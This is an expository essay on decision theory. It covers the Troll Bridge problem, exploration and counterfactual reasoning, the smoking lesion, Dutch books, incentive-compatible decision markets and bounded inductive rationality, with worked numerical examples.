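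There is at least one way to block the argument. Every version of it needs the step "if the agent could prove that crossing is bad, it would believe it and not cross". That step holds for an ordinary logical inductor because traders can bet without limit on a proved statement until its price rises. One variant of the algorithm limits the number of bets a trader can make. The traders that bet based on the proof may then be unable to move the price far enough, so the agent might see a proof that the bridge would collapse and disbelieve it. Without that step, Löb's theorem does not apply, so the proof need not exist and the agent can cross.

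This remedy is uncomfortable because the agent avoids the problem by being willing to disbelieve a theorem. Demski has instead looked for an agent that crosses and still assigns probability 1 to everything it has proved. Such an agent seems to need counterfactual expectations that it doesn't derive from its conditional ones.

### An ordinary learner at the same bridge

The troll can also defeat a program that does no logical reasoning, though in a less interesting way. For example, a reinforcement learner might keep a running average of its reward from crossing, explore on 1 day in 100, and otherwise pick the action with the higher estimated reward. The troll destroys the bridge whenever this learner crosses to explore.

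If the learner starts with an estimate of −8 for crossing, it crosses only when exploring, loses 10 each time, and lowers its estimate towards −10. If it starts with an estimate of +5, it crosses on the first ordinary day, gets 10, and keeps crossing. Its average settles at about 9.9, with rare collapses on exploration days. The first learner has ordinary false pessimism. Forced exploration makes it worse, and a better starting belief would have prevented it. A better starting belief would not help the reasoning agent, because the proof does not depend on what the agent believed at the start.

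Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, who study reinforcement learning in problems like Newcomb's, prove that a learner of this type can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent has that policy. Both habits at the bridge are ratifiable, so the theorem permits either. If the learner normally crosses, the reward for crossing is 10. If it normally wades, a crossing can only be an exploration step, so the reward is −10 and wading is better.

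Demski considers a harsher troll, which destroys the bridge unless the learner already has a record of good crossings. No learner can then get its first good crossing, whatever it believes at the start. But he doesn't think this reveals a fault in the learner, because every crossing it tries goes badly and so it has reason to stop.

### Is it a mistake to refuse?

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning sounded quite sensible in plain English. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. So the bridge would blow up, and the agent should not cross.

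Demski partly agreed. He illustrated what still bothered him with a chess player who could force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next moves. She concludes that if she made the move, she would probably miss the checkmate, so she doesn't make it. She should have worked out what the move leads to before considering what it shows about her.

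The commenter reasonably replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day, and who has just made two foolish moves, should be wary of a third move that looks brilliant. Demski agreed, and also accepted that a foolish-looking move can be evidence of more foolishness to come. But he maintained that the inference is circular if the move looks foolish *only* because the player expects to follow it with mistakes, and she expects the mistakes only because the move looks foolish. He was willing to grant that the agent in the first version might be reasoning sensibly, since an agent that requires proof has an independent reason never to take an unprovable risk. The agent that weighs probabilities has no such reason, so he thought its reasoning was plainly circular.

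This seems like the right distinction. The first agent wades because its designers told it to act only on proof, and it would wade even if it had no opinion about the collapse. The second has instructions to take good bets, but it turns down a bet of 10 against a millionth.

Other critics say the problem is unfair because the agent does control whether PA is consistent, at least in the sense that matters for choosing. Demski thinks the first version depends on this point. Another commenter suggested that the agent's conclusion would be correct if someone else drew it. An engineer who knew the program and saw the agent start across the bridge would be right to infer that its logic had failed and to expect an explosion. The agent makes the same inference while it is still deciding whether to cross.

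A more technical objection is that the proof depends on the last line of the agent's program. If that line made the agent cross by default instead of wading, crossing would no longer show that PA is inconsistent, and the proof would fail. Demski answers that it would be worrying enough if an agent's sanity depended on its default action. He also changes the troll so that it destroys the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses by default. The new agent no longer seems to control whether PA is consistent, but circular reasoning still makes it certain that the bridge would collapse. He had not checked this variant in detail. In the probabilistic version, he changes the troll in the same way for an agent that crosses when the two values are equal.

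Demski deliberately changes the troll to suit each decision theory, though this may look like cheating. For each theory, he chooses a kind of crossing that its own supporters would call unreasonable, then asks whether the theory distinguishes that kind of crossing from a reasonable one.

Someone also proposed that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the proof. Demski objects that the proof is short. An agent that stopped early enough to miss it would be acting on its first thoughts, which are usually poor. If it wrongly decided that some line of thought was harmful, it would also have no way of finding out.

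None of the objections fully vindicates the chicken rule. An agent without the rule is exposed to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common than trolls, but an agent with it can fail in the troll bridge problem. Demski doesn't expect many real situations to involve a troll, and he allows that the problem may be too hard to solve, so that we have to accept that agents will sometimes reason like this.

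### The smoker, and a move that nobody expected

Decision theorists have argued for decades over the smoking lesion, a medical thought experiment with the same structure. In it, smoking does no harm, but some people are born with a lesion that makes them want to smoke and also gives them cancer.

Suppose 10 per cent of people have the lesion. Of these, 90 per cent smoke and 80 per cent get cancer. Among everyone else, 10 per cent smoke and 1 per cent get cancer. Half of all smokers then have the lesion, so about 40 per cent of smokers get cancer, compared with about 2 per cent of non-smokers. If smoking is worth +1 and cancer −100, the expected value is about −39.5 given smoking and −2 given not smoking. An agent that goes by these figures will not smoke. But its choice has no effect on whether it has the lesion, so refusing only deprives it of the pleasure of smoking, worth 1.

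At the troll bridge, inconsistent logic takes the place of the lesion, since it would cause both the agent's crossing and the collapse. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", because he has never been satisfied with the original. A common defence of the agent in the original is that it can notice its own craving. Once it has, smoking gives it no further evidence about the lesion, and its conditional expectations for smoking and not smoking differ only by the pleasure. The agent at the bridge cannot inspect its logic for inconsistency as it might notice a craving. The smoker's evidence also comes from medical figures about other people, while the agent at the bridge proves from its own program that the bridge will collapse if it crosses.

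Game theorists meet the problem when a player makes a move that theory calls irrational. Suppose Ann and Bob take turns to stop a game or let it go on, with these payoffs:

| What happens | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 1 | 0 |
| Ann continues, Bob stops | 0 | 2 |
| Both continue, then Ann stops | 3 | 1 |
| Both continue, then Ann continues again | 2 | 4 |

The usual analysis, called backward induction, starts with the last move. Ann would stop there, because stopping gives her 3 and continuing gives her 2. Bob foresees this, so he would stop on his move and take 2 instead of 1. Ann foresees that, so she stops at once and takes 1.

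But Bob gets to move only if Ann has already made a move that is a mistake according to the analysis. If he concludes that she tends to make mistakes, he may expect another one. Continuing is better for him if he thinks there is more than a 1 in 3 chance that she will continue on the last move. If he continues because he thinks her first move was a mistake, she can stop and collect 3, which means that the move was not a mistake.

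To decide whether to stop, Ann therefore has to know what an unexpected move would show about her. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued in 1996 that arguments about such games need to distinguish between two kinds of "if", one about what a move would cause and one about what someone would have reason to believe on learning of it. Continuing would not damage Ann's ability to choose well on her last move, even though Bob might reasonably doubt that ability after seeing her continue. Ann has to take his doubts into account when she predicts what he will do, but she has no reason to share them when she predicts her own last move. The agent at the troll bridge does, in effect, share such doubts about itself, because it has only one kind of "if" and uses it for both purposes.

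### Exploring is not choosing

An exploratory crossing can differ from a chosen one even without a troll. Garrabrant points out that an agent that explores has two ways of taking the same action, which can differ in how long they take and how well others can predict them. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the agent never learns from its trials of the ten how taking it habitually would affect the prediction, so it gives up the much larger reward it would get for being predicted to take the five.

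Bell and colleagues' theorem suggests that more practice would not teach an ordinary reward learner to settle on the five either. With the prediction held fixed, an agent that had settled on the five would always do slightly better by taking the ten. Taking the five is therefore not ratifiable, and a learner that chooses actions by their estimated values cannot settle on it.

The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Garrabrant imagines an exploring agent whose opponent is about as powerful as it is and tries to do whatever the agent does. They begin by cooperating. Occasionally the agent defects at random, which the opponent can't foresee, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2. The agent learns that defecting gets it more and starts to defect regularly. The opponent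 learns to expect this and defects too, so both end up with 1.

Here exploration makes a bad habit look good, which is the opposite of its effect at the troll bridge. In both cases the agent's records are accurate, but the agent errs by applying them to actions taken for a different reason. The transfer assumption behind forced exploration, that chosen actions have the same results as random ones, is false here.

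More trials cannot test that assumption. Suppose the agent at the river thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the bridge is sound but guarded by a troll that destroys it only during exploratory crossings, and a 0.4 chance that the bridge is rotten. A deliberate crossing is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = +2. The agent then makes a hundred exploratory crossings, and the bridge collapses every time. Each collapse was equally likely under both hypotheses, so each likelihood ratio is 1, and a deliberate crossing is still worth +2. An agent that just averaged its results would put the value at −10 and never cross by choice.

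An ordinary plank bridge, with no troll, holds or breaks regardless of why the agent crosses, so a trial crossing is good evidence about a deliberate one. Trials are least reliable when something in the world predicts the agent or reads its program. Designers can sometimes make the trial more like the deliberate choice by having the agent try out whole policies instead of single actions. In the Newcomb-like problems that abramdemski considers, a predictor with enough time to work out which policy the agent has picked will respond to that policy, so the agent can learn how well the policy does once it is settled. But an agent that picks a policy at random still hasn't chosen it on its merits, and the troll destroys the bridge under that agent as well.

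## Keeping estimates of untaken actions accurate without forced trials

The agent at the troll bridge refuses a safe crossing because it infers the value of crossing from its beliefs about itself. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski (2021) considers an agent that instead holds a separate belief about what each action would lead to, which it doesn't derive from anything else. He credits Eisenstat with much of the idea.

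On this account, "if I crossed, I would get 10" is a basic statement with its own probability, like "it will rain tomorrow". The only rule for it is that if the statement is true and the agent crosses, the agent gets 10. The agent can therefore refute the statement by crossing and getting something else. If the agent wades instead, the rule doesn't constrain its beliefs about crossing.

Demski compares this to probability theory, whose axioms require, for example, that the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1, but don't determine how likely rain is. He likewise looks for a few rules that separate reasonable counterfactual beliefs from unreasonable ones, and gives up looking for a procedure that finds the correct ones. The simplest agent of this kind always takes the action with the highest counterfactual expectation, without a chicken rule or an exploration step.

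The Troll Bridge proof needs the step "if the agent could prove that crossing is bad, it would not cross", which fails here. Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectation is +10 for crossing and 0 for wading, and it proves that crossing yields −10. The proof lowers its conditional expectation, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at +10, so the agent crosses. Expecting to gain is a good reason to cross, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets 10. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the agent can still assign probability 1 to everything it proves.

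A harsher troll might destroy the bridge whenever an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski answers that this troll would punish everyone who doesn't decide by conditional expectations. Agents who do decide that way never cross, so no agent could cross safely, and refusing to cross would not be a mistake.

Commenters asked how the agent should revise these beliefs. An agent that keeps its estimate at +10 whatever happens passes the test only by luck. If it revises its counterfactual beliefs by systematic rules, the rules may resemble a logic, and a troll could respond to inconsistencies in them. Demski agreed this was a serious concern.

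The same freedom also allows ordinary false pessimism. If an agent believes it would get −10 for crossing a safe bridge, and so wades instead, it never breaks the one rule.

### Betting against one's own counterfactuals

Demski derives a further constraint from a Dutch book, a series of bets that an agent accepts one at a time but that together are sure to lose it money. Suppose the agent at the river is still deliberating and thinks there is a 0.2 chance that it will cross today. Its conditional expectation for crossing is +6, but its counterfactual expectation is −8. A bookmaker offers it a contract that pays nothing if the agent wades. If the agent crosses, the contract pays the agent's payoff from crossing plus 8, and the agent owes the difference if that sum is negative.

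1. Before it decides, the agent values the contract by its ordinary beliefs, as it would any other bet. That gives 0.2 × (6 + 8) = 2.8, so it gladly pays 2.
2. When it decides, it goes by its counterfactual expectations. Crossing would bring −8, so the contract would pay −8 + 8 = 0. It would also pay 0 if the agent waded. The bookmaker offers 1 to buy the contract back, and the agent accepts.

The agent has lost 1, whatever it does next. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a related argument against causal decision theory, which values actions by what they cause. They describe a choice in which a follower of the theory loses money on average, and extend it to a Dutch book spread over time.

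Demski concludes that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones. To avoid bringing back the troll bridge problem, he requires only that the two be equal in fact. The agent must not compute one from the other, so they can still differ under a supposition, such as that crossing is provably bad. At the troll bridge, both expectations for crossing can be +10, so the bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

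The argument is weakest when the agent is very unlikely to take the feared action, which is when a frightened agent most needs it. Demski's earlier post, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, points out that the loss is proportional to the probability of the action. In the example, the bookmaker can take at most 0.2 × 14 = 2.8. If the agent gave crossing a probability of 0.001, he could take at most 0.014, and if it were certain to wade, he could take nothing.

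A Dutch book argument also requires only that the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations agree. If both are −8 for crossing a sound bridge, this bookmaker can't exploit the agent, and the agent will keep wading forever instead of using the bridge.

### Eleven dollars for the box not taken

Demski uses a repeated Newcomb's problem to show how an agent with basic counterfactuals can keep a wrong estimate of an action it doesn't take. The small box holds $1. The big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent's beliefs come from a logical inductor, whose traders back one of two hypotheses. The physical hypothesis treats the contents of the boxes as fixed, so taking both is always worth $1 more. On the logical hypothesis, taking only the big box yields $10 and taking both yields $1.

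Suppose the physical hypothesis dominates the market, and traders think the agent is equally likely to take one box or both.

| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Logical hypothesis, at all times | 10 | 1 |
| Physical hypothesis, before the choice | 5 | 6 |
| Physical hypothesis, after the agent takes one | 10 | 11 |
| Physical hypothesis, after the agent takes both | 0 | 1 |

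Traders who back the logical hypothesis only break even, although it is right about whichever action the agent takes. Suppose one of them buys a share in the payoff of taking one box at $5 and sells a share in the payoff of taking both at $6. If the agent takes one box and gets $10, the trader gains $5 on the first share. But the market still follows the physical hypothesis, so it now prices the payoff of taking both boxes at $11, and the trader loses $5 on the second share. If the agent takes both boxes, the trader loses $5 on the first share and gains $5 on the second. Because the trader gains no wealth either way, the market continues to follow the physical hypothesis.

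The agent believes that taking both boxes always pays $1 more, so it normally takes both and gets $1. If it takes one box as an experiment, it gets $10 and concludes that taking both would have paid $11. Even a real trial does not correct this error, because it concerns the action not taken in that round, and no later round settles the $11 estimate. Over a thousand rounds the agent collects about $1,000 when it could have had $10,000. Demski has not proved that the error must last, and he leaves open whether backers of the logical hypothesis lose money or merely fail to make any.

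Eisenstat once defended the agent by arguing that it might believe the predictor puts $10 in the box to reward experimenting, and would leave the box empty if the agent took it for the money. No experiment could refute this belief. Demski replies that a learning rule that preserves such beliefs also keeps the agent from learning by experiment in easy cases like the five-and-ten problem.

Conditional contracts would change the result, because the market would refund the bet on the action the agent didn't take and the trader who was right would keep the gain of 5. The same kind of refund that protects a false price from correction in the five-and-ten problem would protect a true price here. But if traders build a conditional contract from ordinary bets, its price responds to any proof that crossing is bad, so the Troll Bridge proof works again. Demski would like a contract with the same refund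 that doesn't respond to such proofs, though he thinks an agent that used it would probably still need the chicken rule.

He says that he has not constructed this theory and that his post is a rough snapshot of unfinished work. Among other questions, the post leaves open when an agent that could rewrite itself would keep its way of deciding. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results on that question for several versions of updateless decision theory, but the 2021 proposals are not versions of that theory.

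### Trials that the agent chooses for itself

Demski's agents experiment only when they expect to gain by it. Commenters on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a post that grades agents partly on how well they predict the result of the action they take, disagreed about whether this differs from an exploration step. One called exploration a hack. Another asked why almost every algorithm for bandit problems relies on it. The reply was that a bandit problem has many rounds, so a sensible agent would want the information an early trial provides for later ones. When there is only a single choice, a forced trial serves just to make conditional probabilities well defined.

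In the river example, as before, a trial is worth N − 9 to an agent that expects N visits, or N − 900 if the agent loses 1,000 in a collapse instead of 10. Today's crossing contributes −8 to the N − 9. The remaining N − 1 is the value of the information, because there is a 0.1 chance that the bridge holds, in which case the agent gains 10 on each of its other N − 1 visits.

In general, if the bridge holds with probability p, each safe crossing gains G and a collapse costs L once, a trial is worthwhile if

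N > (1 − p)L / (pG)

An agent with 500 visits ahead of it tests the bridge when L is 10 and refuses when L is 1,000. It will not change its mind later, because it learns nothing about the bridge by wading, and N, the number of visits left, falls each time. So a strong enough fear stops voluntary trials too, even though the agent has reasoned correctly from its beliefs.

Patience helps only if the feared loss doesn't grow with the agent's future. If a collapse would mean a loss of 10 on each of the N remaining days, the trial is worth N − 9N = −8N, so the agent has more reason to refuse it the longer it expects to live.

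The same arithmetic gives the value of evidence gathered from the bank. A perfect inspection would let the agent cross on all N visits if the bridge is sound and on none if it is rotten, so it is worth 0.1 × 10 × N = N, minus whatever the agent gives up to get it. Before that subtraction, the inspection is worth 9 more than a trial if the agent loses 10 in a collapse, and 900 more if it loses 1,000. In the second case, the agent with 500 visits ahead would give up as much as 500 for the inspection, though it would never test the bridge by crossing.

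Demski therefore expects any guarantee of learning to need an assumption about irreversible traps. The easiest version would assume that the world has no traps and that the agent is almost certain of this. He would prefer to show that only a belief in traps can keep a patient agent from exploring enough. He has also argued that a gap between an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations is a reason to run a test, since a test could show which is wrong. Neither idea would lead an agent that fears a trap to cross the bridge.

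### A person who corrects the estimates

An agent on its own never sees the result of an action it doesn't take, but Demski points out that a person could give it feedback on its counterfactual estimates. In the repeated Newcomb case, after the agent took one box, someone who understood the predictor could tell it that taking both would have earned $1. The market would then settle the second bet at 1 instead of 11. The trader who backed the logical hypothesis would gain 5 on each share, and traders like it would soon control the price.

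Unlike a mentor who acts in the agent's place, this person doesn't have to do anything dangerous. An engineer could correct the agent's estimate of the bridge each day while the agent kept wading. But what the agent learns depends entirely on what the engineer knows. If she also mistakes a sound bridge for a rotten one, she will settle the bet at −10 and ruin the traders who were right.

Because nobody wants to grade every alternative to every decision, Demski suggests that people concentrate on the estimates that look badly wrong. This would catch an agent that valued a ten-dollar bill at nothing, but it would miss a fear that the person grading shares, because that fear wouldn't look wrong to them.

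The form of the feedback also matters. Demski has heard that people are not very good at giving numerical rewards, and he thinks they are even worse at judging the total value of an outcome, because they have to foresee everything that follows from it. People find it easier to approve or disapprove of an action, but an agent that learns from approval makes less use of its own planning and knowledge of the world. Demski also considers asking people for better and better bounds on the total value, a model he calls interesting but unrealistic.

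His most ambitious suggestion is to model the person as a logical inductor, whose early judgments can be terrible as long as they improve with thought. He assumes throughout that nobody has corrupted the feedback and that the person has good information about traps.

### Paying for forecasts of what nobody will do

Someone who gives such feedback may also have reasons to mislead. Economists have studied this problem in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed. In these markets, experts bet on the outcome each action would have, a decision maker picks the action with the best forecast, and the market cancels all bets on the others.

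Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager who must hire one of two developers, A and B. The market gives A a 60 per cent chance of finishing the project on time and B an 80 per cent chance. An expert believes the true figures are 70 and 80 per cent. If she reports honestly, she improves only the forecast for A, and she earns nothing because the manager hires B. If she pushes the forecast for B below 70 per cent, the manager hires A and pays her for improving that forecast. Nobody finds out that she lied about B, because B never gets the job.

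Suppose the market pays experts for reducing the squared error of a forecast. If the manager hires A, she expects to earn (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 for moving A from 0.6 to 0.7. She would expect to lose (0.8 − 0.65)² = 0.0225 for moving B from 0.8 to 0.65 if he hired B, but he doesn't.

Chen and colleagues remove the incentive to lie by having the manager choose at random, with every candidate having some chance, and dividing each payment by the probability of the choice that led to it. Suppose he hires the favourite with probability 0.9 and the other developer with probability 0.1. If the expert lies, A is the favourite, and her expected payment is

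0.9 × (0.01 / 0.9) − 0.1 × (0.0225 / 0.1) = −0.0125

If she is honest, it is 0.01. The probabilities cancel, so her expected payment doesn't depend on whom the manager is likely to hire.

They then prove that the random choice is necessary for a market to be strictly proper, meaning that an expert always expects to earn most by reporting exactly what she believes. Every action must have some chance of being taken. Suppose the agent at the river is certain to wade. Two experts agree about wading, but one thinks the bridge is sound and the other thinks it is rotten, so their honest reports differ. An expert's payment can depend only on the report she files and the result of wading. Since the two agree about wading, each report has the same expected payment for both of them. If the "sound" report has the higher expected payment, the expert who believes "rotten" gains by filing it. If the two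 reports have equal expected payments, neither expert has a reason to prefer the truth.

A tiny chance of crossing is enough in principle, but it is expensive. If the agent crosses with probability 0.001, the market must multiply payments for forecasts about crossing by 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that the decision maker might have to pay an unlimited amount if the probability of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero. And if an action destroys the world, the experts who warned against it can't be paid.

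### Good forecasts without a random choice

Other designs get around the theorem by requiring less or by scoring something else. In a later paper, *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues show that a decision maker can get a single expert to recommend the best action in a wide range of cases. One way is to give the expert a share of the proceeds. An expert who gets a tenth of the agent's winnings and knows that the bridge is sound earns 1 by recommending it and 0 by recommending the ford. But if she wrongly fears the bridge, she recommends the ford, earns 0, and doesn't find out that the bridge is sound.

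*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a market in which people report at the same time, without seeing one another's reports. The decision rule does not have to be random, because no participant can be sure which decision will result. Participants must still think every possible decision might be taken, so the design would not work for an action that everyone knows the agent will refuse.

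In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) pay experts to forecast the decision maker's private signal about an action, such as a drill sample from the bridge, rather than the action's outcome. The decision maker can check the forecasts against the signal whatever she decides, so experts do best by forecasting honestly even if she always takes the action that looks best.

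In the simulations, the signal is favourable with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. An expert who gives the bridge a 0.1 chance of being sound should therefore forecast a favourable sample with probability 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.9 × 1/3, or about 0.37. Each favourable sample doubles the odds that the bridge is sound. An agent that starts at odds of 1 to 9 needs four favourable samples from independent drillings to bring the odds to 16 to 9 and make crossing worthwhile.

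This is evidence without a trial, but somebody has to know the figures 2/3 and 1/3. Wang and Pfeiffer say that the decision maker can work out the best rule if she knows these figures, and can otherwise learn the rule. In their simulations, she learned it from the results of the actions she chose. An agent that never crosses could not learn it that way and would have to get the figures from other bridges.

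### Hypotheses that bid for a trial

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, drop the idea that an untaken action has a correct value. Their agent faces an endless series of choices, receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each, and states in advance what it expects to get. It considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

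- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

If the river's rewards are rescaled so that a collapse gives 0, wading 0.5 and a safe crossing 1, an agent that always wades and expects 0.5 meets the first condition. But the hypothesis "cross, and you will get 1" predicts more than 0.5 every day, so the agent has to test it. If the bridge is sound, every test gives the predicted 1, so the hypothesis's shortfall stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate must be 1, and to earn that much on average it has to cross on almost every visit.

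Oesterheld and colleagues build an agent that holds an auction before each choice. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The highest bidder picks the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance every round, which shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit. In one of their examples, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n.

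If the bridge is rotten, the hypothesis that recommends crossing must save up a little over 0.5 to outbid wading, and it loses that money each time it wins. If this hypothesis is first on the list, the agent crosses about 29 times in the first million rounds. After each collapse, the total number of rounds must grow by about 65 per cent before the next crossing, so crossings become very rare but never stop. If the hypothesis is tenth, the first crossing comes after roughly 3 × 10²¹ rounds, even if the bridge is sound. The theory's guarantees apply only in the limit, and the delay before a useful trial can be enormous.

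These trials do not need random numbers. On the day of a test, the winning bid becomes the agent's own estimate, so the agent takes the action from which it expects the most. The trials aren't forced in quite the usual way, but the agent still can't refuse a test that looks dangerous.

In exchange, the agent avoids a problem that comes from giving too much weight to untaken actions. Many learning algorithms aim to minimise regret. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent takes the first option with probability p. That option is worth 1/4 + p/2, and the second is always worth p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option gets 0.75, but its regret is 0.25 because the second option would have given 1. An agent that always takes the second gets 0.25 and has no regret, so minimising regret leads to the smallest reward available. The bounded inductive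 agent doesn't try to estimate what the other option would have been worth, and it learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

### Whether some real trial is unavoidable

Chen and colleagues' theorem shows that no payment scheme can make honesty an expert's best strategy for forecasts that no result will ever test. It doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong, and an expert who is honest anyway needs no incentive. The proof assumes that two experts can disagree about the bridge while agreeing about everything that could affect their pay. That assumption fails in Wang and Pfeiffer's setting, where experts who disagree about the bridge also forecast the drill sample differently, so the theorem doesn't apply.

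Oesterheld and colleagues' theory includes the tests in its definition of rationality, so it can't be used to prove that an agent needs them. An agent does have a good reason to run them if it must do well whatever the truth is and nothing else it sees gives it information about the bridge. It is then like a player whose feedback graph has no arrow pointing to crossing.

But the definition requires tests even when the agent has other evidence. Suppose an agent has a proof that a certain button gives a reward of 0. The hypothesis "press it, and you will get 1" still predicts a higher reward than the agent expects from any other action. Only failed tests count against that hypothesis, so the agent must press the button again and again. The theory lets the agent's designers choose the set of hypotheses, so they could leave out every one that recommends the button. They would then rely on the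 proof, or on their own judgment, to decide which trials to rule out, and if they ruled out the bridge by mistake, the agent would never discover the mistake.

Oesterheld and colleagues can allow so many tests because a bad result loses the agent at most 1 and the agent considers only the current round. Their theory does not account for an action that ruins all later rounds. An agent that must take such an action infinitely often will not survive to benefit from what it learns. Chen and colleagues' decision maker faces the same danger every time she leaves the choice to chance.
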